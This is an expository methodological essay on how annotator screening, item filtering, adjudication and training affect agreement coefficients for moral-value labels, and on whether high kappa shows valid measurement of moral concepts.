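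However, the screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent for a separate group from the same vendors who had taken no screening test. OpenAI did not assign people to these groups at random, so the gap doesn't show that screening lowered agreement. The figures are also weak evidence about agreement on moral questions, because only 6.9 percent of the prompts used to train the model on rankings involved sensitive content, and about 1 percent asked for a moral judgment.

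OpenAI hired the unscreened group to check whether people who hadn't trained the model would like its answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had called it "perilous" to use the same annotators for training and evaluation, because the result shows only that the model fits those annotators. The unscreened group also strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. This is reassuring about the answers' general quality, but it can't show how well the contractors represented other people's views on the few moral questions.

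The InstructGPT paper describes the model as aligned to the preferences of its contractors and of the researchers who wrote their instructions, and it calls the contractors "clearly not representative" of everyone the model would affect. For most comparisons, OpenAI collected only one contractor's ranking to save money, so the data usually cannot show where contractors would have disagreed.

Two later reviews describe such screening as a general method. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) mentions teams that choose annotators with high agreement as "super raters". *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement among annotators and agreement with experts as the two standard screening criteria.

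### Whether annotators who agree are also right

Selecting annotators for agreement would be a good way to find skilled people if annotators who agree with each other also tend to be right. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) examined this in *A Needle in a Haystack* by having annotators judge summaries of documents, a task that has little to do with morality.

The researchers started with 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, each with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 percent. The workers studied definitions and examples, then judged three summaries, and the researchers compared the workers' answers with their own. The last item contained a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Sixty-two of the 200 workers failed this check. Excluding them raised average alpha from 0.25 to 0.41.

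These results are good evidence for screening. Nearly a third of these experienced workers, who had almost perfect records, apparently hadn't read the instructions. Of the rest, 26 made at most one mistake in the test, and 12 of those completed another hour of work. On a later task, eight of the 12 reached an alpha of 0.534, while 276 unscreened workers reached 0.080.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the selected workers' scores with expert judgments on 50 questions. The correlation was 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether the workers were right or wrong. Scores from workers on CloudResearch, a service that helps researchers find reliable annotators, correlated significantly with the selected workers' scores, but their correlation with the experts' was just 0.08. The comparison could detect a strong match, because scores from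 the language model GPT-4 correlated with the experts' at 0.83.

The experts were an imperfect standard, since their own alpha was 0.52. Still, the study shows that a team can select workers who agree with each other much more than other workers do, without being able to show that they are more often correct. Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend a separate check of correctness.

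They also tried selecting workers after the labeling was done, with MACE, a statistical method that estimates each annotator's competence from the labels. At the strictest setting, alpha among the unscreened workers rose from 0.080 to 0.754, but only 7.6 percent of the workers remained, and 12 of the 30 batches of summaries had no labels left. Because the estimates come from the labels themselves, MACE could easily rate annotators with a minority moral view as incompetent.

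### Dropping contested items

A team can get the same rise in kappa by removing items instead of people. If it deletes the 30 disputed acts from the two-view example, kappa for the whole pool rises from 0.71 to 1.00. Views A and B agree on the remaining 70 acts, so a model trained on them could follow either view on new disputed acts. A test set filtered the same way would not reveal which.

In practice, a team has to guess from a few labels which items are contested. Suppose it draws three new annotators to label each of the 100 acts and keeps only the acts on which all three agree. About eight of the 30 disputed acts will remain by chance. The original labels will agree perfectly on the kept acts because the team removed every act with a disagreement, but new annotators from the same pool would have a kappa of about 0.90. A team that filters this way should therefore report kappa from before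 the filtering or from new labels on those acts.

Filtering would probably affect some moral values more than others. Ren and colleagues found noticeably lower alphas for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness in Hoover and colleagues' tweet dataset. Keeping only the tweets with unanimous labels would likely raise the share of care and fairness, and someone might then conclude that people on Twitter seldom talk about the other three.

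*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* took the opposite approach and gave a text a label if at least one annotator had chosen it. This preserves minority readings, but it also preserves every annotator's mistakes and favors the view that applies the label. With three annotators per act, 94 percent of the disputed acts in the example would be labeled "wrong", because only one of the three needs to hold view A.

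Whether to drop an item depends on why annotators disagree about it. Harvey and colleagues separate problems in the data from problems in the instructions. If a reply on Reddit makes no sense without the post above it, no annotator can label it properly, so the team can add the missing context or drop the reply. If the instructions are vague, or the answer depends on an annotator's values, Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions or categories. Dropping the items then would only hide the problem. Some of their interviewees needed a single label per item even though they believed the items were truly ambiguous.

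### A consensus rule for clear examples

Filtering is easier to justify when a project needs clear examples. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) investigated whether language models have separate components for moral judgment or use the same ones for every judgment of conduct. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a few words. "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground" differ morally, while greeting the host at a party and avoiding the host differ in etiquette. Other pairs merely described better and worse things or situations.

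Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which category the researchers had intended. Liga and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept a pair only if at least two thirds of the annotators, meaning four of the five, picked the version intended as better, and at least four saw the intended kind of standard in the pair. Annotators also rated how moral each difference was from 0 to 3, and the median had to be at least 2 for moral pairs and at most 1 for the others.

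The researchers kept 227 pairs. Of the 15 that failed, nine were intended as moral and six as matters of some other norm. In most of them, annotators found a second standard about as relevant as the intended one, and none failed because annotators disagreed about which version was better. Agreement (alpha) was 0.977 on which version was better, 0.738 on the kind of standard, and only 0.335 on how much worse the worse version was, so people disagreed about severity even on pairs written to be clear.

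The filter is legitimate here because the pairs are material for an experiment whose conclusions concern clear cases. Liga and colleagues' main finding is that the same components handle moral and other norms. The filter made this harder to show, because mixed pairs would have made the two groups look more alike. They ran the models on every candidate pair but did not look at any results until the list was final, so they could not choose pairs that suited their hypothesis.

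The rule is less strict than it may seem, because a pair that only 60 percent of people would see as moral would still get at least four of five votes about a third of the time. As a safeguard, Liga and colleagues also planned analyses of the 170 pairs on which all five annotators agreed. The findings may not extend to acts that are both immoral and imprudent, or both rude and unkind, since the filter removed such pairs. The alpha of 0.977 does not show that people agree about morality in general, because the researchers wrote the pairs to have an obvious better version.

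### Expert adjudication

A team that wants to keep its contested items can ask an expert to settle them. In the two-view example, an expert who holds view A would label all 30 disputed acts "wrong", and one who holds view B would label them all "acceptable". If the team publishes the kappa from before adjudication, 0.71, it accurately reports how well the annotators agreed, but one person's opinion decides 30 percent of the final labels.

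This is fine when a platform's policy writers decide what their own policy means. It is riskier when the label should capture a moral concept, because an annotator who disagrees with the rest may be the only one who understood the post. *Are we chasing ghosts?* gives the example of coded language that only members of the targeted minority recognize. An adjudicator from outside that group could easily side with the annotators who missed it.

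Adjudicators usually see only the conflicts, so they don't catch mistakes that all the annotators made. That may be why the German moralization project, which used an adjudicator, still found so many missed cases when it rechecked its test set.

Adjudication is most useful when the team adds the reasons for its decisions to the codebook. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) revised its guidelines after several rounds of discussion and adjudication. The team should keep the original labels after adjudication, just as it should when annotators change labels in discussion.

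### Telling carelessness from dissent

Teams have to screen for careless work, as the 62 workers who failed the attention check show, but they can let readers see whether they also screened for opinion. Suppose everyone in the pool of the earlier example holds view A, but 15 percent answer by tossing a coin. Kappa is then about 0.70, nearly the same as with two opposing views, and removing the careless annotators raises it to 1.00. Readers can tell the two cases apart only from the records of the people the team excluded.

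| | Excluded annotators are careless | Excluded annotators hold view B |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa before exclusion | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Kappa after exclusion | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answers that differ from view A on the 70 undisputed acts | About half | None |
| Answers that differ from view A on the 30 disputed acts | About half | All |
| Kappa among the excluded annotators | About 0 | 1.00 |

A team should therefore report how many people failed, which items they failed on, and agreement before and after removing those people. It should also report how well the excluded people agreed with one another. If they agree well, they probably share either an opinion or a misunderstanding, and the team can ask some of them to explain their answers.

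Measuring agreement between each pair of annotators can also show who is lowering the overall figure. In the study of mental health stigma, three experienced annotators agreed on 62 percent of texts in one round, but agreement fell to 39 percent in the next, when a newcomer joined two of them. The drop came from the newcomer, who agreed with the other two barely more than chance would predict. The team could have raised its agreement immediately by dropping this person, but the low agreement alone doesn't show whether the newcomer was careless, inexperienced or reading the texts differently.

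A team could find out whether excluded annotators share a moral outlook by giving all candidates a questionnaire on moral foundations before the test, then comparing the answers of those who pass with those who fail. This would be a simple extension of the work by Lo and colleagues, who grouped their annotators by their answers to such a questionnaire. *Are we chasing ghosts?* offers a statistical test of whether polarized labels are associated with particular groups of annotators. The paper reports that gender and race significantly affected the labels in four datasets of toxic and hateful text.

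Some evidence of carelessness doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Zhang and colleagues noticed that one of their selected workers agreed poorly with the others, then found that this person had submitted most batches faster than people usually need to read the article. Removing the worker raised alpha from 0.396 to 0.454. Repeating items also helps to distinguish annotators who hold a different view, and so will give the same answers again, from those who answer at random.

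Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although widespread disagreement more likely meant that the tasks were unclear. Harvey and colleagues consider it suitable to remove annotators who ignore the instructions or don't belong to the population the project needs, for example because they had a language model answer for them.

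The safest gold items for a screening test are ones that careful people with different moral views answer the same way. A team can find them by piloting candidate items with a varied group and keeping those with near-unanimous answers. In the two-view example, these would be the 70 undisputed acts. Someone who answers at random would get about half of them wrong, while careful annotators with either view would pass.

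## What a trained annotators' kappa certifies

Suppose a team writes a codebook, trains its annotators, removes the careless ones and measures very high agreement on new posts. Its fairness labels could still measure fairness very well or poorly. A simple statistical model shows how both are possible.

### Three parts of one rating

Imagine that annotators rate how strongly each post expresses concern for fairness, on a scale from 0 to 100. One annotator's ratings differ from post to post for three reasons:

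- **The construct, C.** Some posts really do express more concern for fairness than others.
- **The shared rule component, R.** The codebook or the training leads everyone on the team to rate some posts higher for reasons unrelated to fairness.
- **Individual error, E.** The annotator misreads a post, gets tired or has a habit that nobody else on the team shares.

The rating is the sum of the three parts, X = C + R + E. The parts are assumed to be uncorrelated, and the ratings are scaled to have a total variance of 1. The variances of the parts, c, r and e, therefore satisfy c + r + e = 1, and each is a share of the total variance. A rule such as "look for the word 'equal'" will partly overlap with real concern for fairness. The overlap counts toward C, and R contains only the rest.

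Two annotators on the same team have C and R in common but make separate errors, so their ratings rise and fall together only through C and R. Their covariance is c + r. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are both 1 here, so

agreement = correlation between two annotators = c + r

An annotator's rating and the construct have only C in common, so their covariance is c. The standard deviation of the rating is 1 and that of C is √c, so

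validity = correlation with the construct = c / √c = √c

The shared rule component therefore adds to agreement and contributes nothing to validity.

The model illustrates kappa but is not identical to it. If one annotator always rated posts 20 points higher than another, their ratings would correlate perfectly although they never gave the same number. Agreement coefficients count this constant difference as disagreement. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) point out in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that, for two annotators' numerical ratings, alpha equals the intraclass correlation, which also penalizes such differences. Alpha is therefore about c + r when annotators use the scale in the same way.

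Yes-or-no labels depart further from the model. Suppose the ratings follow a bell curve and each annotator marks "fairness" on the half of the posts they rate highest. If two annotators' ratings correlate at 0.90, they will give the same label to 86 percent of posts, giving a kappa of 0.71. For a rarer label, the same correlation would produce a lower kappa.

### Three invented teams

| Team | Construct (c) | Shared rule (r) | Individual error (e) | Agreement | Validity |
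|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Trained on a poor rule | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Trained on a good rule | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The untrained annotators mostly add their own errors. Under the poor rule, annotators might count the words in a post that appear on a list of fairness words. They then make almost no individual errors, because counting is easy. But they also stop using some of what they understood before, and they all give a low rating to the post about the sister who trained three better-paid colleagues. Agreement rises from 0.25 to 0.90, while validity falls slightly. Under the good rule, annotators might rate how strongly the writer objects to somebody getting less than they are due, with examples that settle common doubts.

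Both trained teams would publish the same coefficient. If annotators mark the top half of posts as before, an annotator on the good-rule team labels about 85 percent of posts correctly, and one on the poor-rule team about 65 percent. An untrained annotator would label 67 percent correctly.

Research on sarcasm offers a real example of such a poor rule. Van Enschot, Spooren and colleagues (2024) recount in *Taming our wild data* that many researchers have identified sarcasm by looking for particular words, such as "yeah right", to raise reliability. Anyone can find those words reliably. But "Gerald Ford was a great president. Yeah right" is more likely to be sarcastic when a Democrat says it than when a Republican does, and plenty of sarcasm contains no such words.

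### Averaging many annotators

Averaging many people's ratings shrinks individual error, as it did for the German tweets, but keeps C and R whole. With n annotators, the variance of the average is c + r + e/n, so its correlation with the construct is

validity of the average = √(c / (c + r + e/n))

For 20 untrained annotators this is √(0.25 / 0.2875), or 0.93, so their average follows the construct closely even though they barely agree with one another. For the poor-rule team, the figure approaches a limit of √(0.20 / 0.90), or 0.47, as annotators are added, because they all make the same mistakes and averaging doesn't remove them.

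In the model, a single annotator trained on the good rule has a validity of 0.89, and it would take 12 untrained annotators per post to match that. For a corpus of 16,000 comments, training therefore reduces the number of ratings needed from 192,000 to 16,000.

The figure of 0.93 depends on the assumption that untrained annotators share no bias. Real people probably share some. For instance, they might all take an angry tone as a sign that the writer feels unfairly treated, without any codebook telling them to. Suppose this habit accounts for 0.10 of the variance and the construct for only 0.15. Agreement is still 0.25, the same as without the habit, but the average of 20 people has a validity of 0.72, and adding more people can never raise it past 0.77. Shared bias is a particular risk when a project recruits everyone from one university or one crowdsourcing site.

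### A ceiling on validity and no floor

Because c cannot exceed c + r, validity cannot exceed the square root of agreement. If two annotators' ratings correlate at 0.25, neither annotator's ratings can correlate with the construct above 0.50. If they correlate at 0.64, the limit is 0.80, and at 0.90 it is 0.95. Low agreement is therefore evidence against a dataset with one annotator's label per post, however good the codebook looks.

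High agreement does not guarantee a minimum value of c. In the model, c can be 0 even when r is 0.90, in which case annotators agree very well about something unrelated to fairness.

Van Enschot and colleagues describe research in which researchers counted spelling errors in children's dictations with 100 percent agreement. The number of errors a child made in dictation correlated at only 0.11 to 0.17 with the number in the child's own writing, so the two measures shared between 1 and 3 percent of their variance. The researchers had counted correctly, but their agreement on dictations was almost no evidence of how well children spell in their own texts, where they can avoid words they find hard and concentrate on what they want to say.

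The ceiling for an average is higher, because the average is more reliable than any one person's ratings. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend against using Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, to show that annotators agree, but they accept it as a measure of how reliable an average is. Alpha would be 0.87 for the 20 untrained annotators in the model and 0.99 for 20 annotators with the poor rule, so a very reliable average can have the same flaw as a very reliable annotator.

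All of this assumes that each post has one true value of C. In a survey of people's own moral views, posts have no such value, and the model's "individual error" includes the opinions that the survey is meant to record.

### What the coefficient supports

A high kappa from a sound test supports the claim that annotators trained in this way apply this procedure interchangeably to items like these. If the team replaced one annotator with another who had the same training, most labels would stay the same.

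It matters whether annotators are interchangeable because in most large corpora each annotator labels only some of the posts. If they were not, an apparent difference between two topics might only reflect who labeled them. High agreement also shows that the category can be defined clearly. Spooren and Degand (2010), in *Coding coherence relations*, take it as a sign that the written instructions state the intended interpretation explicitly enough for coders to apply it. This inference is safest when the annotators had only the instructions to guide them.

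Agreement among trained annotators doesn't automatically extend to other annotators. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) describes a field observation method for measuring how engaged students are in class. Trainees may start collecting data once they reach a kappa of 0.6 with a certified trainer, which shows that they judge students much as the trainer does. If the trainer counted only raised hands as engagement, trainees who learned to do the same would pass easily, and all of them would miss the students who follow quietly. In the moral datasets, annotators were often students at one university, and for the Reddit corpus the team chose five of 27 annotators partly for their agreement. The kappas for these datasets describe agreement among those particular annotators after that preparation.

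The test items also limit the claim. Hayes and Krippendorff require them to be a random sample, or close to one, of the material the team wants to describe. In their example, five people rated 40 newspaper articles by how likely a political challenger seemed to win. Alpha was 0.76, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81, and the estimated probability that the true value was below 0.80 was about 95 percent. The interval accounts for the uncertainty of sampling 40 articles from a larger set, all published in the week before the election. It doesn't apply to articles about a different kind of race, and a kappa for tweets about one protest doesn't apply to tweets about another.

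The timing of the check also matters. Spooren and Degand labeled how the Dutch word *want* ("because") connects two pieces of a conversation. They had used their codebook before, but when they returned to it they disagreed so much in the first round that they didn't bother to calculate a coefficient. They suggest treating the first 20 or so items as practice. Checking agreement during that practice would understate later agreement, and checking after annotators have settled their differences overstates how well they agree when working separately. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, describe a project in which two experts judged whether texts were factually consistent. Fleiss' kappa was 0.486 when the experts worked separately and 0.851 after they had discussed every disagreement. Only the first figure indicates how closely another such pair might agree.

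Finally, a pooled kappa may not describe agreement on any single category. In their second round, Spooren and Degand labeled 19 usable fragments of conversation for several things. Kappa was 0.62 for the attitude expressed before *want*, such as a fact or an opinion, but 0.32 for the attitude expressed after it and 0.38 for the type of connection. The average, 0.44, is not close to the first figure and overstates the other two. With so few fragments, some of the spread is probably chance, but the same two experts used the same codebook and material throughout. Spooren and Degand recommend reporting agreement on each category separately, and readers who want to use only the purity labels in a moral dataset need the same breakdown.

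### The case for trained, interchangeable annotators

Klaus Krippendorff, whose alpha and thresholds so many projects use, has a good answer to anyone who complains that agreement isn't correctness. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement with a text-analysis program, distinguishes three kinds of reliability:

- **Stability:** the same person labels the same items the same way again.
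- **Replicability:** different people who work separately from the same instructions produce the same labels.
- **Accuracy:** the labels match a trusted standard.

Accuracy would be the best evidence, but trusted standards are rare, and a team that had one for every item would not need annotators. Stability is weaker evidence because a person can consistently repeat a misunderstanding that no one else shares. Krippendorff therefore recommends replicability as the best test that researchers can normally carry out.

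Krippendorff requires annotators to work only from written instructions, without discussing the task with one another. Their qualifications must be common enough for the team to replace any of them. There should be enough annotators to represent the variety of people who will rely on the data, and two may be too few. The team must be able to describe any training, or any selection for ability, well enough for others to repeat it. Krippendorff warns that undocumented training, annotators who are close acquaintances, and doubts settled by consensus all produce deceptively high agreement.

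Under these conditions, a label's meaning no longer depends on who assigned it. A reader can look up "fairness" in the codebook and see what kind of text the label describes. The conditions also make the model's shared rule component visible, because whatever annotators have in common besides the construct should be written down. This is a considerable advantage over using untrained annotators, whose shared biases nobody has recorded.

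High agreement does not make the rule component small. Krippendorff writes that perfectly replicable data would perfectly represent the phenomena, but the poor-rule team is a counterexample. Anyone could learn to count words from a list, and the counts would be perfectly replicable, but they would still be a bad measure of concern for fairness.

Many published agreement figures also don't meet Krippendorff's conditions. *Developing Shared Ways of Seeing Data*, a review of how research teams reach agreement, notes that few studies report how their analysts came to interpret data the same way. A team that trained its annotators for two months in unrecorded meetings can't cite Krippendorff to defend its figure, because he gives that practice as a reason to distrust the result.

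Another argument for training is that some distinctions take practice to recognize. Most people seeing their first chest X-ray would disagree about which shadows matter. Trained radiologists agree more, and few people would consider the untrained view a valuable alternative perspective. Moral categories could be similar, as with the annotator who had to learn that purity covers a vandalized grave.

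Agreement and judgment can improve together. Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment in which people graded students' short answers to reading questions. When the graders compared two answers instead of categorizing each one, alpha rose from 0.66 to 0.80 and accuracy improved by 13 percent. The graders had a new procedure rather than more training, but the result shows that a team can reduce individual error without making everyone wrong in the same way.

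The comparison with radiology is limited because moral labels can't be checked against an independent test. Doctors can follow up an X-ray with a biopsy, so they have evidence that training teaches radiologists to detect tumors and not just to agree with one another. The experts on the German moralization project found more moralizations than the students did and agreed with one another more. They may have been better at recognizing moralizations, but there is no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm it.

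The defense is most convincing when the rule itself is the target, as when a platform wants moderators to apply its policy. The target in the model is then C + R, and an annotator's correlation with it is √(c + r), or 0.95 for both trained teams. The poor-rule team's ratings have a validity of 0.45 as a measure of concern for fairness and 0.95 as a record of what the rule prescribes. This assumes that annotators learned the policy as written. An unwritten habit they picked up in meetings would also count as part of R, even though it isn't in the policy.

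### The objection from qualitative research

Some qualitative researchers reject agreement scores altogether. In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke compare versions of thematic analysis, a family of methods for finding patterns of meaning in material such as interviews. Some versions use a fixed codebook, several independent annotators and a kappa. Others use a codebook but don't treat agreement as a measure of quality. In Braun and Clarke's own version, which they call reflexive, a researcher repeatedly rereads the material and develops an interpretation without a codebook. Because the researcher's background and judgment help produce the interpretation, Braun and Clarke see no sense in trying to show that another person would have reached it too.

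The University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis* argues that a high agreement score may show only that training taught two people to code alike, not that their coding is accurate. It adds that codebooks often lead to superficial codes, because several people have to be able to apply the codes identically.

The claim that agreement can come from shared training alone is correct. The poor-rule team is an example, and a reader can accept the claim without holding any particular philosophy of interpretation. The warning about superficial codes is also plausible for moral labels. A team under pressure to raise kappa will be tempted to drop whatever its annotators find hard to agree on, such as irony or an unstated accusation, and these may be a large part of how people talk about fairness.

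Training doesn't always produce agreement. In the studies of moral foundations in the news, even students who trained for months reached an alpha of only 0.14. A team that gets high agreement has therefore learned that people can apply its category consistently, which is not true of every category. This finding applies only to the category as the codebook defines it.

Braun and Clarke also claim that reliability scores are meaningless for their kind of work, because no accurate reading exists for annotators to converge on. In the model, this means there is no C. Someone who publishes a dataset of posts labeled for fairness can hardly accept this, since each label is a claim that a post does or doesn't express fairness.

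Qualitative researchers disagree about this. *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) argues that agreement checks can make an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate. *Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter on coding language, takes a middle position that fits moral labels well. Some features of a text are clear to almost any reader. When an interviewee says she was reading over Gerald Dworkin, most people can tell that she is mentioning an author. Other features are nearly invisible from outside. For example, only the speaker may know whether he is lying. The chapter values agreement mainly as a check that researchers have defined their categories clearly enough for others to use.

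Moral expressions vary in how much their meaning depends on context. "It's unfair that she earns less" is clear, while "But sure, we're a family here" depends on the reader knowing that some companies call themselves families and that people joke about it. Annotators need little training to label the first sentence, and their agreement on it probably reflects its meaning. The less information a text gives annotators, the more any agreement must come from something else they share, such as a common background or a rule.

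### The objection from measurement

Harvey and colleagues accept that annotation is measurement and that labels can be right or wrong. They object instead that teams treat agreement as a substitute for the truth. Their evidence comes from ten interviews and a review of 132 publications. They trace problems with labels to five sources: the annotator may ignore the instructions, the instructions may leave the answer open, the item may contain too little information, the answer may depend on the annotator's values, or the annotator may be the wrong kind of person for the task.

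Several of these problems can produce either disagreement or agreement. If a codebook doesn't cover sarcasm, annotators who work alone will handle sarcastic posts differently, which adds to individual error. If they all learn the project leader's habit of taking such posts literally, the same gap adds to the shared rule component, and kappa will be high. Similarly, a team with mixed political values will disagree about some posts on which a team with shared values would be unanimous. Thomas and colleagues argue that when annotators from different professional backgrounds agree on a difficult item, it is likely to be an unusually clear example. In the model, such annotators share less of R, so more of their agreement has to come from C.

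The interviews suggest why teams keep relying on kappa even when they know its limits. Four of the ten researchers said that high agreement doesn't necessarily mean correct labels. Yet interviewees felt they often needed a high agreement score for others to accept their data, and one described "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing. When Harvey and colleagues asked about having annotators relabel the same items later, one interviewee doubted that anyone had ever done it.

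Interviews with ten researchers in North America, recruited partly through one another, cannot show how common these attitudes are. The review covers papers about annotation quality, which probably contain more complaints than the average paper that publishes labels. Even so, a single team with a shared misunderstanding is enough to show that agreement doesn't guarantee validity. The interviews and the review show that r in the model can be large, but not how large it usually is or how often a high kappa comes with a bad measure.

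### Where the two sides really differ

Krippendorff and his critics agree on much. He distinguishes agreement from accuracy and, like them, is suspicious of undocumented training. Harvey and colleagues don't want teams to stop measuring agreement.

Krippendorff argues that knowledge an annotator can't write down contaminates the data, because another person with the same instructions couldn't reproduce it, while Braun and Clarke consider such knowledge the researcher's most useful resource. Their view suits a researcher who publishes an interpretation of 20 interviews, because the researcher can quote the passages and argue for the reading, and readers can judge it for themselves. A dataset with 16,000 labels contains no such arguments, and its users can't ask the annotators what they meant. Krippendorff's requirement is the right one for datasets because users need to be able to look up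 what the labels mean. A team that relies on unwritten expertise should at least find out how much the labels depend on it.

Harvey and colleagues disagree with Krippendorff about what evidence a team should give its users when no trusted standard exists. Under Krippendorff's reasoning, the team can treat replicability as the best available evidence. Harvey and colleagues want separate evidence of validity, and they think a team can get some without knowing the right answer for every item. For instance, if annotators who learned the concept from an unrelated codebook give similar ratings, the shared rule component is a less likely explanation for the agreement.

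For moral concepts, Harvey and colleagues have the better case, because no policy writer can settle what fairness or purity means. The team chose the rule and knows which alternatives it rejected and which posts its annotators found hard. Users of the data see only the final labels and a kappa, which would be equally high whether r was 0.10 or 0.70.

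## Testing whether labels follow the moral concept or only the rule

A team with a high kappa can investigate what produced it by having people relabel some of the posts under different conditions, asking them for their reasons, or comparing the labels with something outside the dataset. The six tests below are in the order a project could run them. Each can detect some kinds of shared rule but miss others.

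### Random assignment with and without the codebook

Before the main labeling starts, the team can randomly split a few dozen people into three groups that all label the same posts. The first group gets only a plain question, such as "Is the writer complaining that something is unfair?" The second gets the codebook, and the third gets the codebook and the full training. Röttger and colleagues ran a similar three-group experiment with 60 people and 200 posts, so the test is affordable.

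Kappa will probably rise from the first group to the third whatever the training teaches, so the team should also compare the groups' majority answers. If training only makes people more careful, individuals move closer to the answer most untrained people already gave and few majorities change, whereas a new rule changes some of them. In Ross and colleagues' study, showing people Twitter's definition of hateful conduct apparently had little effect on which tweets they called hateful, since the share of people who called each tweet hateful correlated at 0.895 between the groups with and without the definition.

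The most useful posts for this test are those where applying the codebook's cue gives a different label from applying the moral concept. Suppose annotators have learned to mark fairness when a writer mentions that somebody got less than somebody else. Annotators who rely only on that cue would mark "My brother got the smaller bedroom, but he picked it," which isn't a complaint, and miss "The coach's nephew is captain again. What a surprise," which complains of favoritism without mentioning that anyone got less.

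In a hypothetical test, a trained team labels 160 ordinary posts and 40 posts of this kind. The researchers compare the team's majority labels with those of a panel of 100 untrained people.

| Posts | Number | Trained labels that match the panel | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 | 150 | 94% |
| Cue and concept come apart | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| All | 200 | 160 | 80% |

The trained annotators matched the panel on 80 percent of posts overall, but on only a quarter of the 40 difficult ones, where tossing a coin would have matched it on about half. This suggests that they were following the cue. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 89 to 97 percent for the ordinary posts and 14 to 40 percent for the difficult ones.

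The failure would be even harder to see in a random sample. If only 2 percent of the corpus consists of such posts, 200 random posts will include about four of them, and the expected overall match is 92 percent. That may be good enough for estimating how often people complain of unfairness, but not for comparing two groups of writers if one of them mostly complains through sarcasm, because the labels would miss many of that group's complaints.

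If the group that got only the codebook matches the panel on 35 of the 40 posts, the trained annotators probably picked up the cue in their training sessions rather than from the codebook. Several trainers should run those sessions, or the result may reflect one trainer's habits.

The choice of posts can also mislead. If the team picks the 40 posts after seeing where the groups disagree, a low match is guaranteed, so somebody who didn't write the codebook should choose them beforehand. If the panel splits 52 to 48 on a post, its majority is a poor standard, so the team should also report how large the majorities were.

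### Whether the untrained panel is right

The trained team could object that 100 untrained people are not an authority on fairness. They may all miss an allusion, or treat every angry post as a complaint about injustice. Individuals are also inconsistent. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) presented people with the same choices between kidney patients ten times over two weeks. Their answers were unstable enough that the paper warns that AI tools modeled on such choices could depart from people's values.

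Shared misunderstandings, for example of a technical term like "purity", are a bigger problem than inconsistency, because random wavering largely cancels out in the majority vote of a 100-person panel and shared misunderstandings don't. Good training should correct such misunderstandings and so change some of the panel's majority answers.

A mismatch with the panel therefore shows that training changed how people label, but not whether it improved their labels. To side with the trained annotators, the team needs grounds that don't come from its own codebook:

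- **Missing knowledge.** The panel may not know that some companies like to call themselves families. The team can explain this and ask again.
- **A convincing reason.** The team can show half the panel a reason for the trained annotators' label and the other half an equally well-written reason for the opposite label. If only the first reason changes people's minds, that supports the trained label. If both do, people may simply be agreeing with whatever they read.
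- **The writer's own account.** For labels that record what a post expresses, the team can sometimes ask its author. Authors may misremember or make excuses, but they haven't learned the codebook.
- **Independent specialists.** People who know the moral theory but have never seen the codebook may give the same answer as the trained annotators.

In the example, these grounds would probably favor the panel, because almost everyone who understands the remark about the coach's nephew would agree that it is a complaint about unfairness.

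The panel has more authority in a survey of people's own moral views and almost none when a platform wants labels that follow its policy.

### A new team with only the codebook

Once the codebook is final, the researchers can send it to people who have never met the original annotators and have them label the same posts without further help. If the new annotators agree with the original ones about as well as the original ones agree with each other, the labels don't depend on anything said in meetings. If agreement is high within each team but low between them, unwritten habits probably account for part of the original team's kappa.

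A bad rule can easily pass this test. The fairness cue in the example is simple to write down, so a new team would repeat most of the same mistakes. A good result shows that the labels follow the written codebook, which readers can then inspect.

When the teams disagree, researchers should check whether the teams have different concepts or only different thresholds. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* reports that the newcomer whose arrival lowered agreement found stigma in 66.7 percent of items, compared with 30.0 and 24.7 percent for the two returning annotators. The newcomer may have understood stigma differently or needed less evidence before marking it, but one person and a small set of items are not enough to tell which. With several people on each team, researchers could rank the posts separately for each team by the share of its annotators who marked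 them. Similar rankings would suggest a difference in threshold, which a few written examples might fix.

It is also better to recruit more than one new team, because a single team might do badly for reasons unrelated to the codebook. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) repeated whole data collections and found that agreement on one task differed by 0.21 between two of the repetitions.

### Two codebooks from one theory

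A written rule that passes the previous test may still be peculiar to the people who wrote it. Two groups of researchers can check this by independently writing codebooks from the same description of a moral theory, then training separate annotators to label the same posts.

If both codebooks capture the concept, annotators with different codebooks should agree almost as well as annotators who share one. If annotators mainly learn their own codebook's rule, agreement will be high within each team and much lower between teams. In the variance model, the correlation is c + r within a team and about c between teams, provided that the two codebooks capture the concept equally well and their rules are otherwise unrelated. If the correlation within each team is 0.90, a correlation of 0.80 between teams implies that the shared rule component, r, is 0.10, while a correlation of 0.20 implies that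 it is 0.70.

The codebooks have to be independent. Trager and colleagues wrote their Reddit guide by updating the one for the older tweets, so agreement between those two would partly reflect shared wording. Even writers who never meet may choose the same convenient cue, such as the word "deserve", and their teams would then agree for the wrong reason. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because the theory may be so vague that both codebooks are reasonable readings of it, in which case better training won't help.

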